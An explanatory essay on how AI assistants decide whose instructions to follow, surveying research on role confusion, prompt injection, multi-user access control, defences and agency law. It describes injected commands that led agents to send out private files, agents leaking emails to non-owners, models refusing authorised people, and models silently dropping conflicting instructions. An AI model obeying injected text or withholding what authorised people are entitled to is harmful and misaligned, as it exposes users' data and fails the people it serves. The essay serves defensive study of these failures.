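The first scenario has two scores. The selection score is an F1 score, which is twice the number of valid instructions the model accepted, divided by the total number it accepted plus the total number that were valid. If four instructions are valid and the model accepts three of them and one invalid one, it scores 2 × 3 / (4 + 4), or 75%. The execution score measures whether the response obeys the instructions, using constraints that a program can check, such as a word limit.

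In the second scenario, the privacy score measures how well the model keeps information from unauthorised people, and the utility score measures how well it serves authorised ones. The table gives some of the models' scores, out of a best possible 100.

| Model | Selection | Execution | Privacy | Utility | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
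| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.9 | 79.9 | 77.3 | 97.5 | 62.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 82.5 | 100.0 | 61.2 | 59.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.8 | 29.8 | 82.2 | 59.2 | 23.0 |

The best models are good at choosing which instructions to follow, but most models carried them out less well when people disagreed. GPT-5.6 Sol's execution score fell from 94.2 with compatible instructions to 86.8 with conflicting ones, and Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 86 to 62. GLM-5.3's fell by only three points.

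Confusion between speakers explains only part of the fall. Yang and colleagues reran the conflict cases on four older models, showing each model only one request from a person with the highest authority. Qwen3-30B's score rose by 11 points and GPT-4o mini's by 6. GPT-5.2's score barely changed and Claude Sonnet 4.5's dropped by 7, so the other people's requests don't seem to have been the problem for those two models.

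The meeting scenario gives clearer evidence that keeping track of several people is hard. When one organiser answered on behalf of all the participants, with the same constraints, the success rates of the four models rose by 15 to 32 points. (The absolute rates are less certain, because success also depended on which model played the participants.)

Models may also use their own assumptions about who is in charge. In another test, the most junior person had the highest authority, and the instructions explained that authority depended on who owned the task, not on job titles. Claude Sonnet 4.5's execution score was 6.7 points lower than when titles and authority agreed, while the other three models were hardly affected. An assistant that assumes senior titles carry authority might obey a vice-president over Omar on a question only Omar can decide.

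### Protecting a secret by refusing everyone

A model can score high on privacy while often refusing requests it should grant. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never gave confidential information to the wrong person, but its utility score of 60.4 means authorised people often didn't get what they were entitled to. Claude Sonnet 5 had a higher utility score, 84.1, but leaked more. GLM-5.3 did well on both, so the trade-off is avoidable.

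The presence of other people seems to cause some of these refusals. Yang and colleagues repeated the access-control cases with only one person talking to the model. GPT-5.2's utility score rose from 60.3 to 99.5 when that person was authorised, but its privacy score fell from 100 to 68.1 when the person was unauthorised. In a group, GPT-5.2 apparently withheld information more readily from everyone, which protected the secret but also kept it from some of the people who were allowed to see it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, kept secrets better when it was alone with an attacker.

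Some models also protected private information less well as conversations got longer. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 by the tenth, so testing only the first round would have missed most of the leaks.

Muses-Bench tests only part of principal attribution. Each request is labelled with its speaker's name, and the model is also told each person's authority or who may see the confidential material. The model must connect these facts and resist false claims of permission, but it doesn't have to check whether a message labelled "Omar" came from Omar. In practice, Lee could type "Omar: Yes, pay it" in the middle of his own message unless the software prevents it.

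### What deployed agents did for people who weren't their owners

*Agents of Chaos* shows what can happen without a benchmark's labels. In the study, twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with six agents that had email accounts, files and access to a group chat. Each agent had an owner, who had set it up and controlled it, and everyone else was a non-owner.

The agents did most of what non-owners asked if it didn't look harmful, even when the request had no clear purpose and didn't help the owner. One gave a non-owner a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with that person, and then the contents of nine messages between other people that were more or less private. Another refused to reveal a Social Security number but later sent the whole email that contained it, along with bank and medical details. A non-owner also pressured an agent into promising to leave its owner's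 chat server, though the agent withdrew the promise as soon as the owner objected.

The agents also behaved inconsistently. Two agents had the same owner and ran on the same model, Claude Opus 4.6. When a researcher asked both to move a file, one did it and the other refused. The agent that refused then warned the other, and they agreed to be more careful.

In another case, a researcher emailed these two agents, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over his accounts. Both correctly refused to believe him. But they checked by messaging the owner's chat account, which the email said was stolen. They also rejected every other kind of proof the researcher offered, so an owner who really had lost his accounts could not have convinced them. Dana would have the same trouble if she wrote from a hotel computer after losing her phone.

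*Agents of Chaos* attributes such failures partly to the lack of a "stakeholder model", a representation of whom the agent serves, whom else it deals with and what it owes each of them. Without one, the agents tended to satisfy whoever was speaking "most urgently, recently, or coercively". This explanation fits the cases well, though others are possible. According to the project's website, the agents had "a mandate to be helpful to any researcher who asked", so they were partly doing what their owners had set them up to do. The researchers were also looking for failures and didn't try to estimate how common they were.

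### Designs for shared assistants

One improvement is to give each user a separate role, so that the model receives Dana's and Omar's words under different labels instead of in one user message. Yang and colleagues describe this format but couldn't test it because the interfaces they used didn't support it. Separate roles would make it harder for Lee to add a line in Omar's name if the software assigned the roles correctly and the model respected them.

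A simpler option is to give the model a register of each person's identity and authority, with a procedure for settling conflicts. Yang and colleagues tried this on four models. Execution improved by 7.3 points for Qwen3-30B but fell by 5.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the changes for the other two were too small to be sure of. Removing everyone except the people with the highest authority before the model saw the conversation raised GPT-4o mini's score by 15.3 points. Qwen3-30B's score fell slightly, perhaps because the removed requests had contained useful context.

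A more ambitious design takes these decisions away from the model. Fan, Nie and Dai (2026), in *Harness-MU*, surround a language model with ordinary software that works in four steps:

1. A gatekeeper looks up what each user is allowed to see.
2. A mediator decides whose instructions take priority and gives each user's request its own plan.
3. A separate worker, which is a call to the model containing only one user's conversation, writes each reply.
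4. A checker blocks any reply that contains information its recipient isn't allowed to see.

Because each worker sees only one person's messages, Lee can't insert an instruction into the conversation that produces Omar's reply. All four models that Fan and colleagues tested with this system got a perfect privacy score on Muses-Bench's access-control scenario. Their utility scores also rose, with DeepSeek's going from 0.60 to 0.99 and the GPT model's from 0.26 to 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. Separating the users therefore seems to prevent many unnecessary refusals, although the GPT model still failed authorised people about 40% of the time.

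The perfect privacy scores are less impressive than they sound because the checker blocks replies that contain any of a list of protected strings, and the benchmark uses the same list to count leaks. A reply that hinted at a salary in words not on the list would pass both. The models' scores before the checker was applied are more informative, and ranged from 0.93 to 0.998.

Fan and colleagues also report large gains in following instructions. When users' instructions conflicted, the GPT model's accuracy rose from 31% to 78%. The checker had an advantage here too, since it ran the benchmark's own tests on each reply and let the model correct its mistakes. But at least when instructions were compatible, these corrections explain only a small part of the improvement. The GPT model's accuracy rose from 42% to 83% before any corrections, and to 91% after them.

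The system wasn't tested on arranging meetings, which might be harder for it because the assistant has to combine what different people say. A worker that sees only Lee's messages also can't detect that Omar has just contradicted him, unless the mediator passes that on.

The gatekeeper takes its permissions from a policy written in advance, and it relies on the software having already identified each user. For Dana's group chat, such a policy could allow Dana to approve invoices, Omar to approve new bank details and Lee to do neither. The assistant would then know that Omar's "Yes, go ahead" could authorise the payment, but not whether he was answering its question or Lee's. Some chat services let people attach a reply to a particular message, and if Omar hasn't done that, the assistant can ask him which question he was answering.

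## How do language models judge who is speaking?

A language model should find it much easier to tell whether text came from the user or from an email than to tell which question Omar was answering, because the software labels each message with its role. The role's name follows a marker, which is a reserved token. If someone types the same characters into an email, the software turns them into several ordinary tokens. A thief who writes to Dana's assistant can therefore imitate a marker but can't produce a real one.

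*Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model could find the role of any piece of text simply by looking back to the latest marker and reading the word after it. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, could do this with two layers, and current models have far more. Yet models often go by other cues, such as how the text sounds or where it appears. This causes role confusion, in which a model treats text as if it came from a role other than the one on its label.

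This is partly because the marker comes before the message and isn't attached to the words in it. A model first converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) notes that models of the usual design use the same embedding for a token whether or not its source is trusted. "Pay" therefore starts out identical in Dana's request and in Lee's email, and the model has to work out from the context whose word it is.

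Training may do little to teach a model to identify speakers by the role marker. In ordinary conversations, user messages and program output differ in style, so a model that relies on style will get nearly every role right. Edelman and colleagues argue that several methods of tracking roles work about equally well in training, but that most of them fail when someone deliberately makes the cues conflict.

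### Reading the role inside the model

When a model obeys an instruction in an email, it may have mistaken the instruction for the user's, or it may have identified the source correctly and obeyed anyway. Its behaviour looks the same in both cases. To tell them apart, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell built role probes in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026). These probes use a model's internal activity to estimate which role it assigns to each token.

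A probe trained on real conversations might learn to recognise style instead of role labels, since text with a given label usually has a characteristic style. So Ye and colleagues put identical copies of ordinary web passages into five roles: system, user, tool, the model's private reasoning and its answer to the user. They trained a linear probe to tell the copies apart using only the model's internal activity. Because the words were the same in every copy, the probe could learn only the effect of the labels.

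Ye and colleagues applied the probe to a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model (one that anyone can download and run). The conversation included passages of the model's private reasoning. They changed the labels but not the text, and measured how strongly those passages registered as the model's own reasoning.

| Labels on the conversation | Average probability that the reasoning passages are the model's reasoning |
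|---|---|
| Correct labels | 85% |
| No labels | 83% |
| Everything labelled as the user's | 85% |

With correct labels, the user's text scored only 3% on the same measure and the model's answers 5%, so the probe could clearly distinguish the roles. But the reasoning passages scored just as high when they carried the user's label. The probe had learned only how labels affect the model's internal activity, so the style of the passages must produce much the same activity as the label for reasoning.

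A larger test is closer to Dana's situation. Ye and colleagues took 200 real conversations and moved the users' text under the tool label, where a web page or an email would be. In four open-weight models, the text still registered as the user's with a probability of 76% to 88%, and as a tool's with at most 20%. The label had some effect. In one model, the probability that the text was the user's fell from 99.7% under the correct label to 87.6% under the wrong one. But if a line in Lee's email sounds like Dana talking to her assistant, these models may well register it as hers.

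### Is role confusion the cause?

Ye and colleagues then tested whether role confusion predicts what a model does. They asked an agent to summarise web pages that contained a hidden command to send a private file to an outsider. They presented the same command in 212 ways, which changed how strongly it registered as the user's. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent obeyed 2% of the time in the group where the command registered least as the user's, and 70% in the group where it registered most.

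In another experiment, the researchers gave models harmful requests along with text that resembled the models' own reasoning. The models complied 61% of the time. When they had the text reworded to keep its argument but lose its style, compliance fell to 10%. Absurd justifications worked about as often as plausible ones (60% and 63%). These results suggest that the models weren't assessing the text as they would a stranger's claim.

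Mogford, a professional tester of AI security, repeated parts of the work on gpt-oss-20b and got results in the same direction, but doubted that role confusion was the cause. The probe might measure something that merely accompanies the real cause, in which case changing what it measures wouldn't fix the problem.

To find out, Mogford changed the model's internal activity directly and left the text alone. Pushing the activity in the direction that the probe measures changed the probe's reading but hardly changed the model's behaviour. However, the method was probably too weak to show anything, because pushing in a direction chosen specifically for its link to compliance also had little effect. Replacing the model's whole representation of the misleading passage cut the success rate from 75% to 25%, but a random change of the same size cut it just as much.

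Two other findings made Mogford lean towards the thermometer interpretation. About 95% of the internal difference between the original and reworded passages lay outside the directions the probe uses, and the probe no longer predicted success among passages written in the same style. Still, Mogford used only 16 harmful requests and one model, and considers the question unresolved.

One of the original researchers replied that they had never claimed the probe's direction was itself the cause. Their evidence was the web-page experiment, which varied only how the same command was presented. The researcher argued that if something other than role confusion explained the result, it would have to respond to both real labels and false claims about the source, and make the model comply, which would make it the same thing as role perception.

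This is a fairly good argument, but it assumes that the presentation affected compliance only by changing the apparent role. The 212 versions also differed in their formatting, and some may have made the command easier to notice on a long page. If role confusion is only a symptom, the model might still obey strangers after a developer corrects how it reads roles.

### Who said what?

Edelman and colleagues tested role tracking more directly, by asking models about it. They gave a model a conversation, picked a few words that appeared in it exactly once, and asked it to answer yes or no to whether the message containing those words was a tool result. The software records the source of every message, so the researchers could check each answer.

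This "who said what" test separates two kinds of misleading cue. Content cues are the style and meaning of the words, and structure cues are formatting that suggests where one message ends and another begins. In one version, the content of a passage suggested the wrong role, but the formatting was not misleading. In the other, the formatting was misleading, but the messages contained random web text, so their content gave no clue to the role.

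The models made different mistakes. Misleading structure fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but misleading content rarely did. GPT-5.4 was wrong more often about misleading content than about misleading structure. Few of the models seemed to rely on looking for the real marker, the one method that always works.

Text that combined both kinds of cue misled every model. The researchers gave the models simple office tasks, such as reading an email and adding a meeting to a calendar, and put a second task into the output of a tool. Gemini 3.1 Pro carried out the second task 72.5% of the time, and every other model did so more than 95% of the time. Both tasks came from the same harmless collection, so the only reason to refuse the second was its source.

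Edelman and colleagues ran a harder test using tasks from AgentDojo, a standard set of security tests for agents that includes some obviously malicious requests. They compared how often a model carried out a request when it came from the user and when it appeared in tool output.

| Model | Carried out when the user asked | Carried out when it arrived in tool output |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% |
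| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% |

Claude Opus 5 carried out the fewest requests from the user. It must have refused because of what the requests asked for, since their source made practically no difference. It might do whatever a stranger asked if the request looked ordinary, as Lee's does. These rates would probably be lower in a real product, because the researchers let the misleading text contain any characters, and many products filter or alter what their tools return.

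### What training against attacks teaches

Developers train models to resist prompt injection. Edelman and colleagues used a two-layer toy model to study whether this training teaches models to track roles. The artificial conversations had user, assistant and tool messages, each type with its own typical vocabulary, and the model had to respond differently to users and tools.

After ordinary training, the toy model handled normal conversations almost perfectly and resisted misleading structure, but misleading content fooled it because it judged the role from the nearby words. After the researchers trained it on examples of misleading content, it resisted those, but misleading structure now fooled it, and the combination of the two still did. It had started using formatting without learning to tell real markers from imitations.

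A full-sized model, Qwen3.5-27B, gave a similar result. Before fine-tuning, both kinds of cue misled it completely in the "who said what" test. The researchers fine-tuned one copy against misleading content and another against misleading structure. Each copy did very well on new examples of the kind it had trained on, but training against structure didn't help with content. Training against content helped slightly with a few kinds of misleading structure, where accuracy rose to 36.2% at best, but it didn't help with imitations of Qwen's own format.

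Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found earlier signs of this in *The Illusion of Role Separation*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data modelled on the instruction hierarchy of Wallace and colleagues, then gave it a restriction along with a sentence that lifted the restriction. The model should obey that sentence if it is in the system message and refuse if it comes from the user.

| Model | Refused when the user lifted the restriction | Refused when the system message lifted it |
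|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 before fine-tuning | 100% | 74% |
| GPT-3.5 after fine-tuning | 99.8% | 99.2% |

Both models would have scored nearly perfectly on a test that included only the user's version. But the fine-tuned model had apparently learned to treat the sentence as untrustworthy wherever it appeared, so it was worse at distinguishing the sources than before fine-tuning. An assistant like this would keep refusing a payment after Omar had properly waived a check.

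In further experiments, Wang and colleagues found two shortcuts that models use instead of a message's role. They trained Llama 3 8B to treat the system message as its task and the user's message as material to work on. One shortcut was the type of task. The training examples put grammar checking and similar tasks in system messages, so the model carried out a request for a grammar check even when it came from the user. Its answers hardly changed when the researchers swapped the contents of the two messages.

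The other shortcut was closeness to the start of the text. When a few harmless general sentences came before the main instruction in the system message, accuracy on one test fell from 100% to below 50%. To check whether distance or the added sentences caused the drop, the researchers changed only the numbers that encode each token's position. As those numbers placed the instruction further from the start, the model gradually stopped treating it as privileged. Ye and colleagues saw something similar with their probes, which registered a system message's text less and less as system text the further it was from the start.

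### Position, role or label?

A system message normally comes first, has the system role and is labeled as a policy, so any of these could be the reason a model follows it. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) separates them with a benchmark called WhoWins, which keeps the wording of each instruction fixed and varies its position, role and label (a written heading that names the source, such as "operator policy").

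WhoWins has 1,080 scenarios, each with a task and up to five instructions that can't all be followed. In one, instructions from the operator, a settings file, the user, a tool result and a saved note each specify a different capitalization style for data field names. A program checks which instruction the reply followed. Laddha and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models, most of them both with and without written reasoning, for a total of 26 configurations and 1,887,356 replies.

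The placement of two conflicting instructions strongly affected which one models followed. Among replies that followed one of the two, 72% to 95% followed the first when both were in the same message, but only 23% to 63% did when the same instructions were in separate messages.

The role mattered too, but by how much depended on the family of models.

| Family | Operator's instruction, sent first, beats a later one | Later instruction beats an earlier one (user, tool or saved note) |
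|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 6–17% | 69–89% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 12–42% | 60–81% |
| gpt-oss | 63–76% | 51–58% |

The Qwen 3 models mostly followed whichever instruction came last. The two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained to prioritize instructions by role, usually followed the operator when they acted. If replies in which they took no action are included, the larger model followed the operator 51% of the time and the smaller one 35%.

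Putting a policy in the system message could even weaken it. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, models followed a policy at the start over a conflicting instruction less often when it was in the real system message than when the same words were in a user message with a heading. The difference appeared in all 26 configurations and ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points. The cause may be the tool descriptions that the software puts next to the system message, rather than the role itself, because the drop didn't appear in formatting tasks, which have no tools. And when the operator's instruction came last, the gpt-oss models followed it about 88% of the time in its real role and only 54% to 63% of the time with just a heading.

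Developers might move their policy to the end of the prompt. This raised the policy's success rate on Qwen 3 by 20 to 48 points, though the policy still lost most conflicts in the majority of configurations. It also relies on the model's tendency to favor recent text, which would help an injected instruction just as much. An assistant usually reads email after receiving its instructions, so an instruction injected through email would usually be more recent than the policy.

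The comparison most relevant to Dana is between the user and a tool result. The larger gpt-oss model followed the user in 69% of decided replies, while Qwen3-14B without written reasoning did so in only 53%, close to an even split. The tool in these tests was a program for reading settings, so following its output was somewhat reasonable. The models might follow an email from a stranger less often.

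The models also rarely mentioned the conflict. In every configuration, at most 2.92% of decided replies to a two-way conflict flagged the disagreement or hedged. The researchers searched for fixed phrases and may have missed some of these replies, but most users would evidently not have learned that the model had dropped an instruction. OpenAI, by contrast, wants its models to point out an odd line in pasted text and ask about it.

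WhoWins used short, harmless instructions, all in English, but language is another cue. In *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), 12 of 13 models followed the higher-ranking instruction more often when the two instructions were in different languages. The average gain was only 3 points, but the models that were worst at following the hierarchy tended to gain most, perhaps because the change of language marked where one source stopped and the next began.

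### Does style really override the label?

Ye and colleagues conclude that a model cannot distinguish between text that sounds like a role and text that actually comes from that role. That seems right for their experiments but too strong as a general rule.

In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) measured how much putting an instruction in the system message affects whether a model follows it. They used 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as "answer in a data format" and "answer in plain prose", and put one in the system message and the other in the user's message. They compared the results with a control in which both instructions were in the user's message. The system role made Gemma-4-31B 45 points more likely to follow an instruction, and gpt-oss-20b 20 points more likely. It made no clear difference to two models, and three followed the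 system message less often than expected from the control. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest drop, at 29 points.

It's interesting that gpt-oss-20b appears in both studies. In the gardening conversation, its internal reading of the reasoning passages ignored the label completely, yet it gave the system role real weight when instructions conflicted. One explanation is that the instructions in the second study were neutral in style, so nothing in the wording contradicted the role. A label may count for a lot when the style is neutral and for very little when the two disagree. That would be bad news for security, because the person who writes the misleading text also chooses its style, and style is much cheaper to forge than a marker. (It's also possible that gpt-oss-20b is simply better at recognising system messages than at telling users from tools.)

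Gemini 3.6 Flash is harder to reconcile with the claim, since misleading content hardly ever affected its answers about who said what. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because those answers don't directly measure the model's internal activity and Ye and colleagues probed only four open-weight models. Overall, though, models seem to rely on different mixtures of style, formatting, position and role. A developer who replaces one model with another may remove one weakness and introduce a different one, and so would have to test again.

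Balp-Straffon and colleagues also looked inside Llama-3.1-8B, which followed the system message in only 10% of conflicts. Just before the model started its reply, a linear probe could predict which instruction it would follow with 97% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier given only the details of the test case reached 80%. So the model has a readable internal signal of which instruction it will follow, even though it rarely follows the system message.

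They then pushed the model's activity towards the system's side. On four of the pairs, this raised the share of replies that followed the system from 13% to 53%. The direction they used was the average of four probes, one for each pair. The direction that best separated the two outcomes raised the share only to 16%. This supports one of Mogford's points, because it shows that a probe can predict behaviour very well and still be a poor guide to changing it.

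### Making the role plainer inside the model

If models make little use of the role marker because it is a weak signal, developers could try a stronger one. Several designs attach the role to every token instead of marking it only once at the start of a message.

*Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024) describes a simple method in which the software gives each token a number from 0 to 3 for the rank of its source. The model learns a vector for each rank and adds it to the token's embedding, so "pay" has a different initial embedding in Dana's request than in Lee's email. This raised accuracy under attack by up to about 16% on one benchmark and 19% on another. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes a similar design that gives each word one embedding in instructions and another in data.

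Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models with a gap of 256 or 512 between the system message and the user's message in the numbers that tell a model each token's position. In a test where attackers tried to extract the system message, Llama resisted 62% of attacks, compared with 33% after ordinary fine-tuning, and Gemma resisted 92%, compared with 70%. The gains against attempts to hijack the model were smaller, and on one test Llama did slightly worse.

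In that comparison, better training data helped Llama more than the gap did. When the researchers added examples with the system's and user's contents swapped, Llama resisted 96% of the extraction attempts. But the swapped examples addressed only the shortcut based on task type, and the researchers later found the one based on position. They expect developers who patch shortcuts one at a time to keep finding new ones.

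In *Multi-Stream LLMs*, Su, Yang and colleagues (2026) make a bigger change. Their models read several sequences side by side, one for each role, instead of one long sequence. A learned vector identifies each token's stream. To test the effect on security, the researchers trained two small models in both formats on the same data, which included no examples of attacks. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

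| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, one stream | Qwen2.5-7B, separate streams | Qwen3-4B, one stream | Qwen3-4B, separate streams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ (instructions hidden in material) | 76% | 42% | 81% | 42% |
| TensorTrust (direct attacks) | 76% | 55% | 75% | 47% |
| Gandalf (repeated attempts to get a secret) | 98% | 96% | 99% | 96% |

The streams roughly halved the success rate of hidden instructions, and the models followed ordinary instructions about as well as before or better. But the streams barely helped against an attacker who could keep trying. The high success rates are partly due to the models having had no safety training, so the comparison between formats is more informative than the rates. Nobody yet knows whether streams would add much to a large model that has already been extensively trained against attacks.

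Edelman and colleagues point out that the studies of role vectors, position gaps and streams didn't test text that imitates the markers. These designs should also help against such text, since nobody can change a token's role vector by writing an email. But models already receive one signal that outsiders can't forge, and they often don't rely on it. A second such signal will help only if training makes the model depend on it, which probably requires many examples where the signal and the style conflict.

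### Comparing the model's reading with the record

Developers can also check how the model interprets roles without changing it. The software has a record of each token's true role. If it could also detect which role the model assigns to each token, it could raise an alarm whenever the two differ.

Edelman and colleagues first tried asking the model who had sent each part of a conversation. In their tests, the model attributed part of a tool's output to someone other than the tool if and only if that part had fooled it. But the extra questions take a lot of computation, and an attacker who knows about the check can write text to evade it. Such text fooled both models they tested and almost always escaped detection.

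So they used linear probes instead, as Ye and colleagues had, but trained them on whole conversations rather than single messages. Conversations made of random tokens worked best, presumably because random text has no style to learn from. The probes separated clean conversations from misleading ones almost perfectly, and also caught the text that had escaped the first check. At false-alarm rates of up to 1%, they did better than probes trained on real examples of attacks. A low false-alarm rate is important for an assistant like Dana's because nearly all of her mail is honest.

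The probes add little computation. According to Edelman and colleagues, Anthropic already uses probes for a related purpose, to flag injected instructions in Claude Opus 5. But a role probe can detect only mistakes about roles. Suppose Dana's assistant correctly registers everything in Lee's message as tool output, including the words "Yes, pay it to the new account". The probe raises no alarm because the model's reading matches the record, but the assistant may still attribute those words to Dana and make the payment.

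## When may someone else's words direct the assistant?

Suppose Dana's finance department sends her a file about claiming travel expenses, and she tells her assistant, "Follow the steps in this file." Dana didn't write the steps and may not have read them. The assistant opens the file with a tool, so it receives the steps as tool output. If the assistant never followed instructions in documents, it would have to refuse Dana's request, even though she is entitled to make it and has made it clearly.

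The rule fails here because Dana has given the finance department's words limited authority to direct the assistant. She presumably wants it to fill in the claim form and attach her receipts. If step 6 is to provide her email password, the assistant would be wrong to follow it, even though it is one of "the steps in this file". The assistant therefore has to work out whether a principal has given someone else's words any authority, and how far that authority goes.

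### Content for a task and authority over it

*IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) distinguishes content supplied for a task from authority delegated to govern it. In its example, a system requires an assistant to follow an authenticated permission checker's decision before carrying out a user's request. The decision arrives as tool output, but an assistant that follows it is obeying the system's rule. A document that merely claims to contain an official decision has no such backing. By the same reasoning, the expenses file has authority only because of what Dana said about it.

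Half of their benchmark covers tool output that has no authority. A user sets a task, and a tool returns text containing instructions to change the answer or take some other action. On average, the 32 model configurations tested resisted these instructions 69.6% of the time. They resisted 80.3% of attempts to make them leak information, but only 49.8% of attempts to change the language or format of the answer. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every time. However, a model could get a perfect score by ignoring every instruction in tool output, so the score doesn't show whether it would follow Dana's file and stop at step 6.

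### A mark that means "do not execute"

Some developers train models to treat certain text as data and never as instructions. *Semantic Overlays* (Penman, 2026) describes an effective way to do this. Software marks text from untrusted sources, and small networks adjust the model's internal activity at the marked words. Nobody can add or remove the mark by writing text. Penman trained these networks on passages with planted instructions, so that the model would answer as if the instructions weren't there.

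He tested the mark on SEP, a benchmark by Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues that hides a harmless question in the material a model is working on. Qwen3.5-9B answered the hidden question 71.7% of the time without the mark and 1.2% of the time with it. When the questions were in the instructions instead, the model still answered 93.1% of them with the mark, about as many as without it.

The mark stops protecting the model when somebody delegates to the marked document. If a developer tells the model to follow the document's steps, it does, and the steps then have the developer's authority. Penman compares this to a web server that runs whatever code a visitor submits. Adding a limit helps only sometimes. In one test, the developer told the model to follow a procedure but never to output a certain string, which the procedure would have produced. The results split four to two across six nearly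 identical versions.

A version of the mark for Llama could cause the opposite mistake. When a user asked the model to answer the question at the end of a marked story, it sometimes summarised the story instead. It should have answered the question, because the user had asked it to.

Both mistakes probably happen because the training examples contained only one relationship between the developer and the marked text, so the model never learned that a document can have authority over some things and not others. Penman suggests training models on bounded delegation, but hasn't tried it.

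### Project files and a hidden quiz question

Coding assistants routinely handle delegation, because users expect them to follow a project's README, the file of instructions that comes with the code. But anyone who can edit the README can add a step to those instructions.

Kao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *You Told Me to Do It*, tested this with 500 real README files to which they added requests to send out private data. They worded the requests in several ways, for example as a command to upload a file, advice to back it up for security, or a company policy that required uploading it. A commercial computer-use agent sent the data in up to 85% of attempts. None of the 15 people in a separate user study noticed the planted instructions.

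Kao and colleagues also tried 18 defences, and none detected the attacks reliably without too many false alarms. This isn't surprising. Legitimate READMEs also contain instructions to download things, run scripts and change settings, so a filter that looks for commands will flag them too.

Checking an instruction against the plan behind the request is more useful. Installing a program rarely requires sending a private file to a stranger. But an attacker can invent a reason to send it, such as the need for a backup. A limit on the delegation is harder to get around with an invented reason. If the user lets the README direct the installation but not the sharing of personal files, the assistant doesn't need to judge whether the backup is a good idea.

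It can also be unclear which text the user has authorized the assistant to follow. *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes an algebra quiz with five printed questions and an optional challenge. One version of the PDF also contained invisible text that software could extract. This text included a sixth question, to solve t² − 11t + 24 = 0, and instructions aimed at AI systems, such as a request to identify themselves.

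Howard asked Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, for "a complete worked answer sheet". Both solved the hidden question correctly and pointed out that it wasn't on the printed page. Codex wrote that it was treating embedded notes to AI as content, not instructions. Neither assistant visibly answered the request to identify itself. Given the ordinary version of the quiz, neither added a sixth question.

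Howard treats the sixth answer as a failure because untrusted content changed the work the assistants believed they had to do. That seems a little harsh. Anyone who asks for answers to a quiz has to let the quiz decide what the questions are, and a hidden question about algebra looks much more like part of the quiz than a request for the model's name does. Still, the user had probably delegated only to the quiz they could see. Solving the question and saying where it came from did little harm here, but the same approach would be dangerous if the hidden item were a sixth payment in a list of five. (Howard ran each assistant only once on each version, so the test can't show how often this happens.)

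### How far does a grant reach?

People rarely state the limits of a task they delegate. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) gives the example "Handle my travel", which leaves open how much the assistant may spend, which airports are acceptable, whether it may buy a non-refundable ticket and who may see the traveller's identity documents. The paper argues that developers should turn such requests into explicit limits that software can enforce. But somebody still has to decide those limits, and the person who wrote "Handle my travel" may not have thought about them.

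Nobody can delegate more authority than they have, however vague the request was. *DelegateGuard* (2026), a design for passing tasks between AI agents, makes this rule precise. Each grant of authority specifies a purpose, the kinds of data it covers, the permitted operations and destinations, and a depth, which limits how many more times the grant can be passed on. An agent can pass on a grant only if the new purpose falls within the old one, the new grant adds no kinds of data, operations or destinations, and its depth is lower.

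In the paper's example, an agent that summarises contracts may read, transform and transmit them, and may send results to the user or to internal systems. It can authorise a second agent to format the summary and send it to the user. It can't let that agent send anything to an outside web address, because it isn't allowed to send anything there itself.

The same rule settles part of Dana's case. She can approve invoices, so she could let Lee tell her assistant which of his approved invoices to pay first. But only Omar can approve a change of bank details, so Dana can't delegate that approval to Lee or to the assistant, however clearly she words the message.

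### What agency law says about authority

The law of agency covers people who act on behalf of others. The standard summary of the American rules is the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency. Under these rules, an agency relationship arises when two people agree that one will act on the other's behalf and under the other's control (*Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, 2006).

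An agent has **actual authority** to do something if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes, based on what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants the agent to do it. Suppose Dana tells her human assistant to pay her routine bills. He has actual authority to pay the usual monthly bill for her website, even though she never mentioned that bill. This authority can end without Dana saying anything if he learns that she has closed the website, because he should then conclude that she no longer wants him to pay for it.

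The American Law Institute also states that an agent must follow lawful instructions from the principal and from "persons designated by the principal". This is very close to the delegation an AI assistant encounters. When Dana said to follow the steps in the file, she designated the finance department for her expenses claim, but she hasn't designated Lee for anything.

According to OpenCasebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025), **apparent authority** depends on what the third party reasonably believes, while actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes. In both cases, the belief must be traceable to the principal's conduct. Suppose Dana tells a hotel that her colleague Sam books her rooms, and later privately tells Sam to stop. If he books another room, Dana may still have to pay, because the hotel relied on what she had told it.

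The hotel would have no such claim if it had only Sam's word that he worked for Dana. The Ninth Circuit's *Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction for American federal courts, states that apparent agency "can never arise solely from the acts of the alleged agent". Likewise, Lee's statement that Dana approved the payment can't create the authority by itself, though it gives the assistant a reason to look for something Dana did.

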